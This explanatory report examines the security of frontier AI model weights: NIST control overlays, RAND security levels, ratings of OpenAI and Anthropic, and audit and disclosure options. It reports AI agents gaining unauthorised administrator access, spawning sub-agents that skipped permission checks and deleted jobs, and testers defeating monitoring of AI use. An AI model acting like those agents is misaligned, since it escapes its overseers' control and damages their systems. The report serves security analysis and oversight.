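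NIST is also preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. Its first plans, from 2025, included overlays for AI agents and one for AI developers. In the slides for *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), NIST argues that the necessary controls "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". In January, NIST (2026) published an outline covering predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. NIST starts from a list of known attacks on AI and looks for catalogue controls that would counter them. It assumes the organisation already has the Moderate baseline in place. That is a reasonable starting point for a company that predicts which customers will leave, but a developer protecting frontier weights should start from a higher baseline.

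### One file, always in use

Older standards mostly protect large numbers of small secrets, such as messages, records and designs. One leaked patient record is a breach, so a hospital cannot accept even a slow leak. Someone stealing model weights, however, needs a large part of the file. RAND considers it unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anyone. A cap on outgoing data can therefore protect a model but would do little for a hospital, which is probably why the catalogue has no control that caps total output.

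The High baseline covers encryption of stored data and of data crossing a network, but it provides much less protection for a file that thousands of chips hold in readable form around the clock. It also omits the catalogue's control for hardware-enforced separation.

### Chips that the computer is supposed to control

In an ordinary server, the main processor and operating system decide which program may read which part of memory. Most standards assume that an organisation can secure a machine by securing these components. This approach works poorly for AI chips, or accelerators, because they have their own memory, which holds the model's weights, and their own links to other accelerators. An intruder who controls the main processor can normally control the accelerator too.

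The control on protected key storage in NIST's catalogue gives the example of a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that serves the whole computer. Thiergart and colleagues instead want keys stored inside the accelerator, where the host computer cannot read them. They also adapt NIST's control on identifying devices so that accelerators must prove their identities to one another without relying on their host computers.

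RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for source-code audits of all hardware in the devices staff use and identifies accelerators and network cards as a particularly large gap. Its SL5 benchmark calls for a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption hardware, but that standard has only four levels. This minor error shows how hard it is to adapt a standard written for small encryption devices to a rack of AI chips.

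### Agents in the staff directory

SP 800-53 has controls for identifying people, devices and services. Every baseline also includes personnel screening and access agreements, but these do little to make an AI agent trustworthy enough for the access it needs.

Many other controls carry over to agents, but the High baseline's requirement that organisations monitor accounts for atypical use is harder to apply. A newly trained model has no record of typical behaviour and may behave differently from the model it replaced, even under the same account.

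The SL5 draft has no controls specific to misaligned AI, but *SL5 Control Catalog* lists "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption that would bring in extra controls. It would make more sense for developers to include these controls by default and justify leaving them out. AI agents have already broken into companies' systems without permission, and a developer close to automating AI research, which is the draft's main use case, will have agents with access to nearly everything except the weights.

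### Ratings that change during training

An organisation that follows SP 800-53 rates a system according to the information in it, and the rating usually stays the same for years because information such as payroll data does not suddenly become more dangerous. But a model's weights can become more dangerous during a single training run, which starts with random numbers and may end with a system that can find unknown software flaws. The developer may not know about this ability until it tests the model.

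The older standards don't link any control to such a test. AI 800-1 partly fills this gap with advice on forecasting before training and on halting, but it sets no capability thresholds. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers set limits on acceptable risk and check them before proceeding to each major stage of development. Neither document specifies what security level each capability requires, so developers still rely on their own frameworks for that.

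Control RA-2 in the catalogue is a suitable place for a trigger. It is in all three baselines and requires an organisation to categorise its systems and the information in them. A developer could specify under this control that it will rate the weights again after every round of capability tests, and that a model able to speed up AI research substantially will need SL4 protection. The developer's auditors could then check whether it had done the tests on time and acted on the results. They would still have to rely on others to assess the science, since few security auditors can judge whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough.

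### Adapt the old standards or write a new one?

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, October 2023) recommended a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, modelled on SP 800-53, which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families. The paper found no such catalogue for AI at the time and called for NIST or an industry body to write one that covered safety as well as security.

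Security work since then has mostly adapted the existing catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. Both RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and the SL5 draft use it. Thiergart and colleagues give three practical reasons for this choice: high-security organisations have long experience with the catalogue, a company that already follows it has less to change, and an overlay makes it easy to see what is new. For example, a security engineer reading the SL5 entry on exfiltration can see one sentence from NIST and a few paragraphs about weights, and so knows what the developer still has to build.

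The incidents of 2026 also support adapting existing standards. OpenAI's agents were unusual intruders, but the weaknesses behind their escape, such as a shared login and poor escalation of warnings, were ordinary, and the High baseline has controls for them. A company that spent two years developing a new standard for AI agents could have suffered the same breach in the meantime.

Adapting an existing standard means sorting out controls that a private AI company has little use for. Even the Low baseline includes one for accepting federal employees' identity cards. Removing such controls is easy, but a security team has limited time to consider hundreds of them. A developer that works through the whole High list before capping outgoing data or requiring two approvals to copy weights would be doing the work in the wrong order. RAND arranges measures by the attacker they help to stop, which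 makes it easier to see what to do first.

A more serious objection is that SP 800-53 was developed around general-purpose office and government systems. Comer and Young would rather design a data centre from scratch with almost nothing in it to attack, whereas an overlay tends to keep the underlying system and add more controls around it. The SL5 draft departs from this approach in places, for example by disconnecting the network from the internet entirely. Its rules on constructing buildings also come from outside SP 800-53, which has no direct equivalent.

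The draft is also incomplete and does not yet include a detailed comparison between SL5 and IL6. A developer starting now would have to work out for itself how hundreds of controls for classified cloud systems apply to a training cluster, and resolve conflicts such as the one over lost keys.

Still, the case for replacing the catalogue is weak. It already contains most of the controls a developer needs, although the standard baselines leave out some of the most important ones. A new catalogue would probably repeat hundreds of these controls in different words. New guidance should focus on capability triggers, security features for accelerators, and rules for agents that hold credentials, which the catalogue barely covers. For the remaining controls, developers mainly need agreed values where the catalogue leaves blanks, such as the maximum output per year and the number of people who may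 copy a model.

Agreement on the text of a standard would not be enough to change what companies do. For years, the Pentagon required its contractors to follow SP 800-171 but largely took their word that they did, until it introduced CMMC to check. RAND has looked for lessons in how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce their security standards.

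## How secure are the leading developers, and how can outsiders tell?

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared able to stop most criminals from stealing their models, but not the intelligence service of a leading state. The evidence is a newspaper report with unnamed sources, a former official who spoke on the record, and Anthropic's admissions.

### The December ratings

On December 4, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put both companies at or slightly below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Daily Sabah and ProtoThema repeated the story without saying who made the assessments, when or how. Reuters could not verify the report.

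The method matters because SL3 has had two definitions since August, when RAND replaced its 2024 outline with a list of 262 controls. A company might meet the outline and still lack dozens of the controls. "Slightly below" is also hard to interpret because the missing controls could be minor or essential.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said more bluntly that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal. She may have relied on the same assessments, so her statement may not be independent evidence, but she made it under her own name.

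OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in securing its weights and that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema and Free Press Journal reported.

### What Anthropic admits

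Anthropic's own documents make the rating more believable. The company's ASL-3 protections do not cover theft by the insiders best placed to steal the weights, so it can hardly claim to be fully at SL3.

In February, Anthropic wrote that defending against such insiders and against states with new attack methods would require investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Its August risk report still excluded both, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard. Its admission about its own security is strong evidence, because the company gains nothing by inventing it. Its claim about rivals is weaker evidence, since Anthropic presumably can't inspect their systems.

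Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. And as Anthropic restricts legitimate access to its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The August report also disclosed how much of its own staff's AI use Anthropic monitors. One monitor covers all extended reasoning from common agent software, and another covers a quarter of the high-impact actions by common coding agents. But for other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the second monitor samples only 0.2%, and all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened there. If the monitor picks requests independently, the chance that it sees at least one of 100 requests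 in an incident is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

and even then it has to recognise the one it sees as suspicious.

In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. New controls would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but monitoring still does not cover all staff and all uses of sensitive clusters. This gap is worrying for weight security because copying a file, unlike deleting jobs, causes no disruption that would reveal it.

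### Comparing the other developers

OpenAI's best-documented weaknesses are those in its own account of the July incidents, in which its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI has described its defences in more general terms. *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*, a news report from around December 2025, lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. Those are the right categories, but a company at any level from SL2 to SL5 could truthfully give the same list.

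The December ratings do not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks set targets for protecting their riskiest models, but the companies' actual security may differ from those targets.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares more companies. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades. The grades cover safety in general, so nobody can convert them into security levels. A company might guard its weights well and still fail because it hardly tests its models. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so their theft matters mainly before release.

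Comparisons based on public admissions can also be unfair to the company that admits the most. The blogger thezvi was grateful for Anthropic's August report because it revealed alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. If customers and legislators treat each disclosure as proof that Anthropic is less secure than a competitor that discloses nothing, other companies will learn to keep their problems private.

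### Time, people and competitors

Security work takes people away from building models. In April, Anthropic began a security effort and gave it priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to the effort, rotated researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

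Later in the year, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from its core model teams to alignment and security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain, outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights are.

A shortage of skilled staff seems to be limiting security. Anthropic filled part of the gap with product engineers and postponed its trial of isolated working to free people for more basic improvements. Money is also a constraint, since OpenAI's monitoring needs an extra 20% of computing.

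The clearest figure for the time security takes comes from Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training from November by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

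Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, the delay uses up about 12% to 23% of the lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

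Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start, so outsiders can't check that the delay happened. There is some evidence that it did. In a prospectus before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed a new model by more than a month to protect the weights better, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But the prospectus is evidence only of the delay, so outsiders still can't tell what the company did with the time.

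Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The work is meant to protect its weights and training systems against attack. In October the company added the security of the underlying computing platform and the physical security of its data centres, both of which matter more as it builds its own data centres. Anthropic notes that security depends on the weakest link, so the items it doesn't finish may matter more than the ones it does.

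### Should governments force the issue?

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require developers to do much more security work. If a law required the same work from every developer, a careful company would no longer fall behind rivals that skip it.

Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that, according to The Decoder, includes security requirements for model weights and infrastructure, civil penalties for false statements, and power for the authorities to block risky models. A company can ask for these rules without contradicting itself even if it does less on its own, since it would prefer its rivals to carry the same burden.

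Others give more weight to speed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the company's earlier promise to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports. A US law would solve only part of this problem, because it would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker also relays a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei's proposals would let large companies write the rules and keep newcomers out, and would do nothing to restrain the officials in charge.

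Le Pogam's worry is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and apply the rules only to models worth stealing. It is a weaker reason to leave those models poorly protected, because a start-up without a frontier model has no frontier weights to protect.

The argument from speed also has a problem on its own terms, because a stolen model can erase a lead faster than a delay can. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the developer delays six weeks and this reduces the chance of theft to 10%, its expected lead is

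(9 − 1.4) × 0.9 ≈ 6.8 months

Without the delay, the expected lead is 9 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of theft. The delay therefore increases the expected lead if *p* would otherwise be more than about 24%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a thief without enough chips would not catch up completely. But someone who wants to stay ahead of China should want to know those probabilities before deciding that security takes too much time.

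### Six ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | What the company promises and which attackers it excludes | Whether the promised controls exist and work |
| Certificate, such as ISO 27001 | That the company manages security in an orderly way | Systems outside the audit, and attackers the standard doesn't consider |
| Hired attack team | A working route to the weights, if the team finds one | Routes it had no time, skill or permission to try |
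| Confidential audit | Whether secret evidence supports the company's claims | Facts that nobody gives the auditor, and later changes |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether staff follow the rules from day to day | Anything beyond the evaluator's access |
| Government assessment | How the defences hold up against methods that only states know | Flaws the agency prefers to keep for its own use |

In its February report, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align the security of its model weights broadly with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. In the same appendix, it excluded leading states and sophisticated insiders from the threats this security was meant to stop. A company can therefore follow all three standards and still expect to lose its weights to a determined state.

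Any check also has to cover the cloud companies that host a developer's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are at most as secure as those companies. It also argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies and probably could not. Part of the dispute is whether the insiders Anthropic excludes from its promise include people at its cloud providers. Whatever the policy means, a thief can use the provider's machines, so an audit of only the developer's own network could miss the easiest route.

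Hired attackers produce the most concrete evidence. A member of METR, the evaluation organisation, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of its August report. The exercise did not include an attempt to steal model weights, so it did not show whether a thief could take them.

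AI may soon do much of the work of testing developers' defenses. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its filters for biological weapons content and compared it with outsiders who had tried to beat the filters for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the humans had weeks to months. Breaking into a well-defended network is a different task, but if automated attacks improve there too, passing a human team's test a year ago will be much weaker evidence that a developer is secure.

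Confidential audits let outsiders examine evidence that a company can't publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, Anthropic gave it five passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A similar review of weight security would let an auditor see the actual limits on outgoing data and the list of people who can copy a model.

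Outside reviews remain optional for the company in most cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one of the August report but had not when thezvi wrote about it. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that METR would review them independently, according to Fortune (2026). Such reviews are useful, but when they begin after an intrusion, they can only help prevent later ones.

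Embedded evaluators would work inside the company for long periods. La Nación reports that Amodei wants the law to give them access similar to an employee's so that they can verify security controls in operation. This would have been useful on the unlogged cluster, where practice no longer matched the written rules. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators and plans to publish a policy proposal on their funding, access and independence by December 15. Kaplan also supports the idea.

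Funding is the hardest of these questions. Anthropic's proposed law would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, but paying the evaluator creates a financial tie. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Assignment would help a good deal, because evaluators would not lose the next contract for reporting bad news. Evaluators with broad access would also need the same vetting as staff, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe them.

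Governments can demand information, but a company may not fully answer a legislator's letter. After Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period its search of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. An agency with legal power to inspect the records could settle such questions. Intelligence agencies could go further and test the company's security using attack methods that no private team has, though the public would probably never see the results.

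### How much assurance is enough?

Outsiders learn little from hearing only that a developer was audited, because audits vary so much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an outside audit of a developer's safety and security can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access to private information, much like the best outside evaluations today. At higher levels, auditors get more access and take less on trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, so it could be strong enough to support an international treaty.

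Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The top two levels need methods that are not yet fully developed.

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a company can stop, while these assurance levels describe how good the evidence for that is. An auditor could have strong evidence that a company is only at SL2, and another company could claim SL4 with no evidence. The December ratings gave a security level for OpenAI and Anthropic but no assurance level, and readers can't work one out because they don't know what access the assessors had. A law or contract would need to specify both a security level and an assurance level.

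The assurance outsiders need about weight security probably depends on whether the developer might lie to them. A careful audit every few months would catch many honest mistakes, such as a cluster that nobody remembered to monitor. But if executives might hide a weakness to avoid a delay, auditors need to choose for themselves which machines to inspect and which employees to interview.

### What to publish and what to hide

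A developer that publishes its defences in detail helps attackers get past them. Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public August report, partly to keep them out of future AI models' training data. That seems reasonable, since a model is more dangerous if it has already learned how to switch off its monitoring.

Redaction also makes it hard to judge what remains. Anthropic lists ten notable controls for its weights. In February it marked a redaction in the description of one of them, the rule requiring a second person's approval. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't identify which six. Suppose a reader relies mainly on two of the controls, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. If the caveats were spread at random, the chance that neither control has one would be only

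(4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 13%

The public can't tell whether the increase means that the controls got weaker or that Anthropic looked harder and described their limits more honestly.

Secrecy also protects less than it might seem to. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and every full-time employee. This lets staff notice false claims, but a foreign intelligence service that has recruited a single employee can read the roadmap too. The redactions therefore mostly keep information from weaker attackers and the public.

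One compromise is to let independent reviewers judge the redactions. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal review team all the removed text and asked them to comment on whether removing it was appropriate. The company said it removed text that would make misuse easier or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. A company has an incentive to stretch the second reason to hide embarrassing information, and an outside reviewer can object if it does.

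Developers could also publish more about results than about methods. If a developer reported that ten outside specialists with access to the code had spent three months trying to copy the weights and failed, customers would learn a lot about its security, and the report would give a thief almost no help. The developer could name the assessor, the date, the systems covered and the attackers considered, but keep the alarm settings and unfixed flaws secret. A bad result is harder to publish because it might encourage an attack, so the company could report it confidentially to a regulator at once and publicly after fixing the problem. Someone outside the company would have to set the deadline for the public report, since a developer that decides when a flaw is fixed could postpone publication indefinitely.
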